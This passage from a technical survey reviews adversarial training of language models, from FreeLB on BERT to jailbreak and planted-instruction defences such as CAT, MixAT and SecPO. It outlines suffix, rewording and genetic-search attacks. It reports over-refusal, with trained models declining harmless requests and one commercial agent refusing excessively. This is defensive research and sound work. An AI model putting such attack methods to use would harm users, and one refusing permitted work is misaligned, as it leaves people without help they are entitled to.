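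"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models" compares two BERT models that took about the same time to train. One was trained for a million steps, using ALUM for the last 500,000. The other was trained without ALUM for 1.6 million steps, since ordinary steps are faster.

| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
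| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| ANLI (accuracy) | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| SQuAD with AddSent distractors (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |

The middle column shows that about half of the gain on ordinary SQuAD questions came from longer training rather than from the perturbations. Longer training explains a smaller share of the gains on the two harder sets. But both sets are fixed collections of difficult examples, so no attack searched for the ALUM model's own weak points.

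ALUM limits each entry of a perturbation to 0.00001, so even for an input of 512 tokens with 768 numbers each, the whole perturbation has a length of at most about 0.006. FreeLB's radii on the main GLUE tasks were larger, between 0.15 and 0.6. Such small perturbations can evidently improve accuracy, but they are far smaller than the distance between two words.

### Results against word-substitution attacks

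Li and colleagues, whose standard limits for attacks appear in the section on fair tests, measured how well this training defends against attacks. They trained BERT with each method and attacked it on 1,000 test items per dataset. Their variant, FreeLB++, removes the radius and takes 30 steps on AG's News and 10 on IMDB. "Data augmentation" means adding pre-generated attack examples to the training data. The last three columns give accuracy under attack.

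| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| AG's News | Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| AG's News | PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| AG's News | FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| AG's News | FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
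| IMDB | Data augmentation | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| IMDB | PGD | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

All three kinds of embedding training improved on ordinary BERT in every column, including clean accuracy. FreeLB++ did best in every attack test except BERT-Attack on AG's News, where it was 2 points behind FreeLB. With 1,000 items, a gap that small could be due to chance.

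Defences built on synonym lists did worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in the papers that introduced them, because the attacker used a different list from the defender. On AG's News, the smoothing method SAFER kept 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler, and the convex-hull methods DNE and ASCC kept about 28% each. When the defender could use the attacker's list, accuracy rose to 46.6% for SAFER, 44.9% for DNE and 39.0% for ASCC. FreeLB++ scored higher than all three without using a synonym list.

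These figures for SAFER come from averaging the model's scores over many altered copies of the text. With voting instead of averaging, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler rose to 78.6%. Li and colleagues warn against reading this as greater robustness. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so changing a single word doesn't change the result, and the attack loses the signal that guides its search.

FreeLB++ helps because it lets the perturbation move further. After t steps of length α, a perturbation is at most tα from its start. If it is confined to a ball of small radius, extra steps only move it around near the edge, but without a limit each step can take it further out. A separate test on AG's News varied the radius and measured accuracy under TextFooler.

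| Radius | PGD training | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 30.5% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| No limit | 45.2% | 45.8% |

The last two rows are the same because no perturbation grew long enough to reach a radius of 1. The improvement may come from training the model on points nearer to real substitutes, since a small ball contains no other tokens. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that more steps explore more of the embedding space, but they did not check how close the perturbations came to other words.

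FreeLB++ may outperform FreeLB partly because Li and colleagues tested an unusually weak version of FreeLB. They give 0.01 as its normal radius, but Zhu and colleagues used at least 0.15 on eight of the nine GLUE tasks. FreeLB's score in the main comparison (31.6%) is close to its score at a radius of 0.01 (30.5%), which suggests that the comparison used a similarly small radius. A developer who copied Zhu and colleagues' settings might therefore already get some of the benefit of FreeLB++.

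### Why training on text edits won in other experiments

In the previous section's HotFlip experiment, training on real character flips protected a classifier much better than training on embedding noise. The benchmark results seem to show the opposite, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | HotFlip experiment | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A network that reads characters | Pretrained BERT |
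| Embedding training | Noise limited by the length of each word's character embeddings | FreeLB++, with 10 or 30 steps and no limit |
| Training on text | New HotFlip edits in every batch | Attack examples generated beforehand |
| Test attack | HotFlip, using gradients and only character flips | Three attacks using output probabilities, with a query limit |

The radius probably matters a lot. On AG's News, data augmentation also beat ordinary FreeLB under TextFooler and TextBugger, and lost only to the version of FreeLB with no limit on the radius. The HotFlip experiment also gave training on text an advantage, because Ebrahimi and colleagues trained and tested with the same kind of edit.

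Generating new attack examples throughout training also seems to matter. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that FreeLB improved accuracy under attack with little extra computation. Training on freshly searched text attacks improved it far more, but took 20 to 270 times as long as ordinary training. Searching for the examples only once, before training, worked less well than adding random substitutions. *TextGrad* (2022) likewise reports that, on film reviews, training on its gradient-guided word substitutions gave higher accuracy under attack than PGD, FreeLB or ASCC in nearly all settings, though it lowered clean accuracy.

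Training on freshly generated text attacks is therefore the stronger defence when a developer has the resources for it and knows what kind of edit to expect. Neither comparison included FreeLB++, so it is unknown how much of the gap a larger radius would close.

### FreeLB on an 8-billion-parameter model

Developers still use FreeLB, though it needs more compute as the model grows. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes a competition entry on formal logic, reports that FreeLB and a simpler consistency loss both scored 57.53 on a base-sized model. The team did not use FreeLB on its larger model because of the extra passes it requires.

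In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) used FreeLB as a baseline on Llama 3 8B, with three steps and radii of 0.15 to 0.6. They tested it on fact checking (FEVER), questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA), commonsense questions (CSQA) and questions about social situations (SIQA). The attacks were misspellings, TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS.

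| Dataset | Undefended, clean | FreeLB, clean | Undefended, attacked | FreeLB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| HotpotQA | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| CSQA | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |
| SIQA | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |

FreeLB raised clean accuracy on all four datasets but lowered accuracy under attack on two of them. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the drops to the mismatch between continuous perturbations in training and discrete edits in the test. But that mismatch exists on all four datasets, so it can't by itself explain why FreeLB helped so much on FEVER and SIQA.

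Some of the figures also call for caution. The undefended model did better on HotpotQA under attack than on clean questions, which shouldn't happen if the attack searches for errors on the same items. On CSQA, its reported accuracy under attack (48.0%) and the attack success rate (63.1%) add up to more than 100%, although the paper defines success as the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. The paper describes all models as fine-tuned, but the 30-point gain on clean SIQA questions, far larger than any in Zhu and colleagues' results, raises the question of whether the undefended model had the same training.

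The hybrid defence chooses between three models for each input and may refuse to answer. It refused 81% of attacked FEVER items and scored 89.4% on the rest, so it correctly answered about 17% of all attacked items, compared with 67% for FreeLB. Refusing is reasonable if the aim is to block tampered inputs, but FreeLB did much better on this dataset if the aim is to answer users who make typing errors.

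### Signs of a badly chosen radius or step size

Most bad settings show up in the loss at each pass, the clean accuracy or the length of the embeddings, all of which take little compute to record during training.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The loss hardly rises between the clean and perturbed text | Radius or step size too small |
| Random noise of the same length works equally well | Too few steps, or steps too short to follow the gradient |
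| The loss rises in the first step and falls in later ones | Steps too long, or a dropout mask that changes between passes |
| Changing the radius has no effect | The perturbation never reaches the limit |
| Clean accuracy falls, or the ordinary loss stops improving | Radius too large, or too much weight on the virtual loss |
| The embeddings keep growing longer | The model is shrinking the relative size of the perturbation |

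Even published settings can show one of these signs. For CoLA, Zhu and colleagues used a radius of 0.2 and three steps of 0.025. When the perturbation has thousands of entries, FreeLB's random start almost always has a length close to ε/√3, here 0.115. Three steps can raise that length to at most 0.19, which is below the radius, so the projection practically never applies. The radius then mainly sets the size of the random start, and most of the perturbation is noise.

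In virtual adversarial training, the radius ε and the weight of the loss have partly interchangeable effects. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues show that for small radii the effect is proportional to the weight times ε², so doubling the radius has about the same effect as quadrupling the weight. They recommend fixing the weight at 1 and tuning only the radius. In their image experiments, the best radius produced images that were almost unrecognisable, and larger ones made the model smooth its predictions over images that no longer looked natural. For text, a developer can check the radius by looking up the token nearest to each perturbed vector. If the perturbed vector for "good" is often nearest to "bad", the radius is too large for a sentiment task.

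The best number of steps also depends on whether the goal is accuracy on clean text or under attack. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD without a limit, then fell. A developer who tunes only on clean text would stop at 5 steps and get a weaker defence, so the validation set should include texts perturbed by an attack that the final test doesn't use.

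## Training large language models with embedding perturbations

FreeLB and similar methods train a classifier to keep the right label when its embeddings move slightly. A chat model has no fixed set of labels, so a developer must first decide which behaviour a perturbation shouldn't change. Researchers have concentrated on two behaviours, declining harmful requests however they are worded and ignoring planted instructions. Planted instructions are commands that an outsider has put into a web page, email or file that the user wants the model to process. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a film review that contains a planted instruction to recommend another film, the model should still just summarise the review.

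An attack on a classifier searches for a perturbation that raises the loss on the correct label. A chat model can fail in many ways, so an attack on it searches for a perturbation that makes a specific harmful reply more likely.

Real attackers usually have to work with text. Suffix attacks add a string of tokens to a request, often chosen with gradients, as in HotFlip. In rewording attacks, another language model rewrites the request until the target complies. Training in embedding space helps against these attacks only if its protection carries over to text.

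### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced two such methods, CAT and CAPO. Each safety example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful reply ŷ, and a safe reply y, which is always the same short refusal. An inner search looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most probable:

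δ* = the δ that maximises log p(ŷ | x + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

Each token has its own radius here, whereas FreeLB has one radius for the whole text. The search takes ten gradient steps. CAT then trains the model to

minimise over θ: E[ −log p(y | x + δ*) + log p(ŷ | x + δ*) ] − E′[ log p(y | x) ]

E averages over the safety examples, and E′ averages over ordinary conversations, where y is a normal helpful answer. Without the E′ term, a model that refused every request would score well on the training objective.

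Suppose that under the perturbation the refusal has a probability of 0.40 and the harmful reply 0.30. The two safety terms are then 0.92 and −1.20, which sum to −0.29. On the clean request the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.01, giving a sum of −4.50, so the perturbation exposes a weakness that doesn't show up on the clean request. The second term can fall without limit, so CAT has cut-offs that stop training from pushing either term too far.

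CAPO needs no ordinary conversations, because it compares the model with its original version, p₀:

h = log[ p(y | x + δ*) / p₀(y | x) ] − log[ p(ŷ | x + δ*) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

minimise over θ: E[ (h − 1/(2β))² ]

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The odds of the refusal over the harmful reply should then be e² ≈ 7.4 times what they were in the original model. Going beyond the target raises the loss again, which keeps the model close to its starting point. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would reverse the aim.)

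CAT and CAPO need far less computation than training on text found by search. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on suffixes, needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to find one example, while CAT and CAPO need 10 of each. A gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping a token, so R2D2 has to try about 500 candidates for every gradient it computes. A small step in embedding space doesn't require these trials. Over a whole training run, R2D2 took 299 times as many passes as CAPO.

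The protection carried over to text attacks. On Zephyr-7B, the rewording attack PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after training with CAT and 40% after R2D2. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted all three main test attacks on every request. But PAIR still often succeeded against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. The test had only 40 requests, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

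Xhonneux and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma with the CAPO loss but no perturbations, and it became no more robust. The perturbations therefore matter, even though they are small. Their radii were 5–10% of the average embedding length, so rounding the perturbed vectors to the nearest token embeddings would nearly always return the original request.

### Starting from a paraphrase

A small region around one wording may not include much of what a rewording attack can produce. *MixAT* (2025) therefore moves the region. If R(x) contains paraphrases of the request that try to persuade the model to comply, the training set of perturbed inputs is

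{ x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Half of the training batches start from a paraphrase and half from the plain request, and all of them then get an embedding perturbation.

The test again used 40 harmful requests. The table counts a request as broken if the model complies when asked directly or under any of six attacks. It also gives the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding XSTest requests that the model answers, and the model's MT-Bench score for conversation quality, here out of 100.

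| Model | Training | Requests broken | Harmless requests answered | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100.0% | 98.8% | 61.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | 53.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 90.0% | 98.0% | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100.0% | 99.2% | 85.3 |
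| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 92.5% | 52.4% | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 15.0% | 40.4% | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 100.0% | 98.8% | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% | 70.3 |

(The paper's text gives 12.5% instead of 15.0% for Zephyr-7B, a difference of one request.)

MixAT is much more robust than CAT on all four models. The paper also describes MixAT's usefulness as high, but this is hard to accept for three of the models, which leave more than half of the harmless requests unanswered.

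Paraphrases and embedding perturbations protect against different attacks, so training on both gives broader protection. On Zephyr-7B, the suffix attack GCG succeeded on 55.0% of requests after training on paraphrases alone, but on only 12.5% after either CAT or MixAT. PAIR succeeded on 55.0% after CAT, 15.0% after training on paraphrases alone, and 0% after MixAT. Alternating between plain paraphrases and perturbed requests, without combining them, worked less well than MixAT, with attacks succeeding on 22.5% of requests on Zephyr-7B and 37.5% on Llama 3 8B. The differences from MixAT were three and five requests, respectively, so the advantage of combining them is uncertain.

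Targeting the perturbations at the current model matters more. Computing them all in advance on the original model roughly doubled the share of requests on which attacks succeeded, to 25% on Zephyr-7B and 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

Training Zephyr-7B cost an estimated $11 with MixAT and $20 with CAT. Each MixAT step takes about 50% longer, but MixAT trains for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding a few suffix attacks to the training halved the share of requests for which an attack succeeded on Zephyr-7B, to 7.5%, but made training nearly eight times as expensive.

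A developer can also get more out of the same perturbations by giving more weight to the ones that do most damage. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average safety loss with

τ · log E[ exp(L/τ) ]

where τ is a positive number that their method, WARDEN, adjusts during training. Take two requests with losses of 0 and 2, so that the average is 1. With τ = 10 the formula gives 1.05, and the harder request gets 55% of the weight. With τ = 1 it gives 1.43, and the harder request gets 88%.

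On Mistral-7B, this cut CAPO's average attack success from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN cut CAT's rate from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of 40 simple, harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues averaged over direct requests, human-written attacks, GCG and a genetic search, but left out PAIR, the attack that succeeded most often against CAT in the MixAT tests.

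### A theory of why it carries over to text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain why training on small changes to embeddings protects a model against attacks that change the text. They analysed a model simple enough to solve. Each prompt contains N examples, each a vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ = w · xᵢ, followed by a new vector whose number the model must predict. The weights w differ between prompts, so the model must infer them from the examples. The model consists of an embedding matrix W, which converts each xᵢ into another vector, and one attention layer without the usual nonlinear step.

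In training, an adversary moves every embedded example by up to ε. In the test, an adversary moves the last M examples by up to ρ before the embedding step, which stands in for a suffix attack on text. Let σ₁ to σ_d be the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches its input in different directions. Fu and Wang prove that the test error is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

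plus a constant. A larger training radius ε makes the denominator larger and the bound lower.

The size of the reduction depends on the scale of W. If the singular values are 1 and 2, the fraction is 17 at ε = 0 and 8.5 at ε = 1. At ε = 0.05, the radius Fu and Wang use on real language models, it is still 17 to three decimal places. The formula therefore predicts a visible benefit only if the smallest singular value is about as small as the radius. Because training produces W, its singular values may also change with ε.

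The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, special starting values for the parameters, and an embedding with no more dimensions than the input. It also assumes that training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. Real attackers swap whole tokens and try to get a harmful reply rather than a numerical error. The theory gives a plausible mechanism, but a lower bound on the worst-case error doesn't prove that the error itself falls, and the result applies to language models only by analogy.

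The bound also suggests making the singular values more equal. If both were 1.5 instead of 1 and 2, the fraction at ε = 0 would drop from 17 to 2. Fu and Wang add a penalty to CAT that is proportional to

(σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the average singular value. They tried this on six language models, with mixed results. On Llama 2 7B, all six test attacks succeeded less often than after CAT, and usefulness barely changed. On Vicuna-7B, all six succeeded more often, but the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model rose from 36.7% to 65.1%. On Llama 3.1 8B, that share fell from 45.7% to 29.7% with little change in robustness.

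Fu and Wang also gave the safety loss a weight of 0.1 in their version and 0.5 in CAT. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna became more useful and less robust. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect, so there is little evidence yet that the penalty does what the theory predicts.

### Planted instructions, where it did not help

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested embedding perturbations against planted instructions and got a negative result. They started from Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model on texts with instructions planted by fixed templates. The loss rewards the model for preferring an answer to the user's task over an answer to the planted instruction. For the embedding version, they inserted ten vectors in or after the planted instruction and adjusted them over five or ten gradient steps to make the model more likely to obey it.

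The experiments covered three positions for the vectors and two numbers of steps. Across these six configurations, fixed test attacks succeeded on 2.2% to 7.0% of items, compared with 1.8% after plain training on the template texts. Some configurations also made the model less capable. With the vectors at a sentence boundary, going from five steps to ten reduced attack success from 3.3% to 2.2%, but it also reduced accuracy from 83.0% to 69.7% on school mathematics problems and from 45.2% to 25.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

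This doesn't directly contradict the results for CAT, because the two experiments perturb different things. CAT slightly shifts the vectors of an existing request, so the perturbed request probably still means the same thing. The other experiment inserts ten vectors that don't have to mean anything, and a model might learn to ignore strange vectors without learning to ignore a well-written planted instruction. Ignoring a planted instruction is also harder than the behaviour CAT trains, which is always the same refusal, because the model must still use the rest of its input to do the user's task.

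The losses also differ. Meta-SecAlign's loss keeps the trained model close to the original model's behaviour on text containing the planted instruction, which the original model tends to follow. In CAPO's loss, the original model receives the unperturbed request. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that training became unstable when the original model received the perturbed request.

The 1.8% baseline also left little room for improvement and is a poor guide to security. A genetic search with up to 800 attempts per item succeeded against the same plain-trained Llama 3.1 8B on 89.1% of items. Chen and colleagues achieved a much larger improvement by training on text. They used a second language model to rewrite each planted instruction up to 240 times to find a version that worked on the current model. This cut the genetic search's success rate to 29.2%. Their new loss, SecPO, cut it further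 to 12.3% by having the original model read the text without the planted instruction. Average scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

Because of the search, training a model with 8 billion parameters took a lot of compute (18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs). But the resulting texts could be reused. Training Qwen3.6-27B on them without a new search reduced the genetic search's success rate from 93.7% to 13.3%.

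### Consistency across token splits

Someone who controls the tokens can also use retokenisation as an attack, by searching for splits that make a model answer a harmful request. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained three models to behave the same way however the prompt is split.

The method drew eight random splits of each prompt. A frozen copy of the model read the standard split, and the model in training was trained to match the copy when reading the standard split and the two random splits on which it currently did worst. One version matched the probabilities of each next token in the reply, and another matched the internal vectors at the end of the prompt.

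Only the prompt is split into tokens at random. Wolf and colleagues prove that splitting the prompt differently leaves the best achievable loss unchanged, because the string determines the right continuation. Splitting the reply at random would raise that loss, because the model could not predict which split would occur. For a word with four equally likely splits, the minimum loss would rise by log 4 = 1.39.

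The table gives results for OLMo-2-7B on 200 harmful requests that were not in the training data, and on the harmless XSTest requests.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Matching, standard splits only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Ready-made answers, random splits | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Matching token probabilities, random splits | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Matching internal vectors, random splits | 3.8% | 6.4% |

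Training on random splits also reduced the attack's success on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but every trained version of Llama refused harmless requests more often than the original did. All three models lost some accuracy on standard benchmarks.

Protection against changed text was less consistent. Matching token probabilities made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to a suffix attack, while matching internal vectors made all three models less vulnerable. Results were mixed against Charmer, a character attack. Random misspellings were easier to resist. Eight character substitutions per request raised OLMo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 19.5% without this training, but both kinds of matching kept it at 1% or less.

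A control experiment relevant to embedding training used only harmless training prompts. The model's internal vectors for harmful requests split in non-standard ways still moved about three quarters of the way towards those for the standard split, but the attack still succeeded on 31.5% of requests. Making the vectors more stable was therefore not enough to keep the model refusing, and the training data had to include harmful requests.

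### Embedding attacks as a stress test

Researchers also use embedding attacks to test defences that don't train on them. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use these attacks to approximate the worst a text attacker could do. Their defence adds "honeypot" replies to the training data. These replies look harmful to automatic judges but are useless in practice, and the model learns to prefer them to replies that would help an attacker.

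Simko and colleagues added honeypots to two existing defences. Threshold training lowers the probability of harmful replies until it falls below a set level. Circuit breaking changes the model's internal vectors for harmful replies so that they no longer resemble the originals. They chose the honeypot settings that did best against embedding attacks, then tested those settings, without further tuning, against a language model trained to write attacks on the defended model. The table gives average success rates according to four automatic judges.

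| Model | Defence | Embedding attack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 72.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Threshold | 51.6% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Threshold and honeypots | 30.6% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breaking | 51.8% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breaking and honeypots | 46.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 59.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Threshold | 33.1% | 74.0% |
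| Qwen3 8B | Threshold and honeypots | 25.9% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Circuit breaking | 45.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Circuit breaking and honeypots | 32.6% | 55.1% |

The embedding attack was supposed to be the worst case, but the text attack succeeded more often in nine of the ten rows, although the two attacks used different numbers of requests. On Llama 3 8B, adding honeypots to circuit breaking reduced the embedding attack's success by 5.3 points but raised the text attack's by 7.2, so relying on the embedding test would have favoured the setting more vulnerable to the text attack. A successful embedding attack does reveal a weakness and can rule out poor defences with little compute, but a defence that resists it still needs to be tested with text.

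### Checks on a claim of robustness

As with classifiers, the final test should use text attacks that were kept out of training and that adapt to the defended model. Chen and colleagues trained on attacks from one search method and tested with three others, including an attacker trained separately against each defended model. The number of attempts also matters, because an attack with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

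Tests for over-refusal should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After MixAT, Llama 3 8B answered 85% of the 40 simple requests but only 40% of the XSTest requests. The tests should also vary the phrasing, because Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politer version of the same request. Over-refusal also affects commercial models. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks in a test of AI agents, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and that excessive refusals contributed substantially to its lower score.

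Multiple-choice tests can fail to show a loss of ability. MixAT lowered Llama 3 8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU by only 1.7 points, but lowered the model's conversation score by 17.7. Xhonneux and colleagues note that such tests usually leave out the chat template, the markers that show a model who is speaking. A model that refuses most requests in a conversation can therefore still score well on them. Testing should also have both the original and trained models write full answers in the format that users will see.
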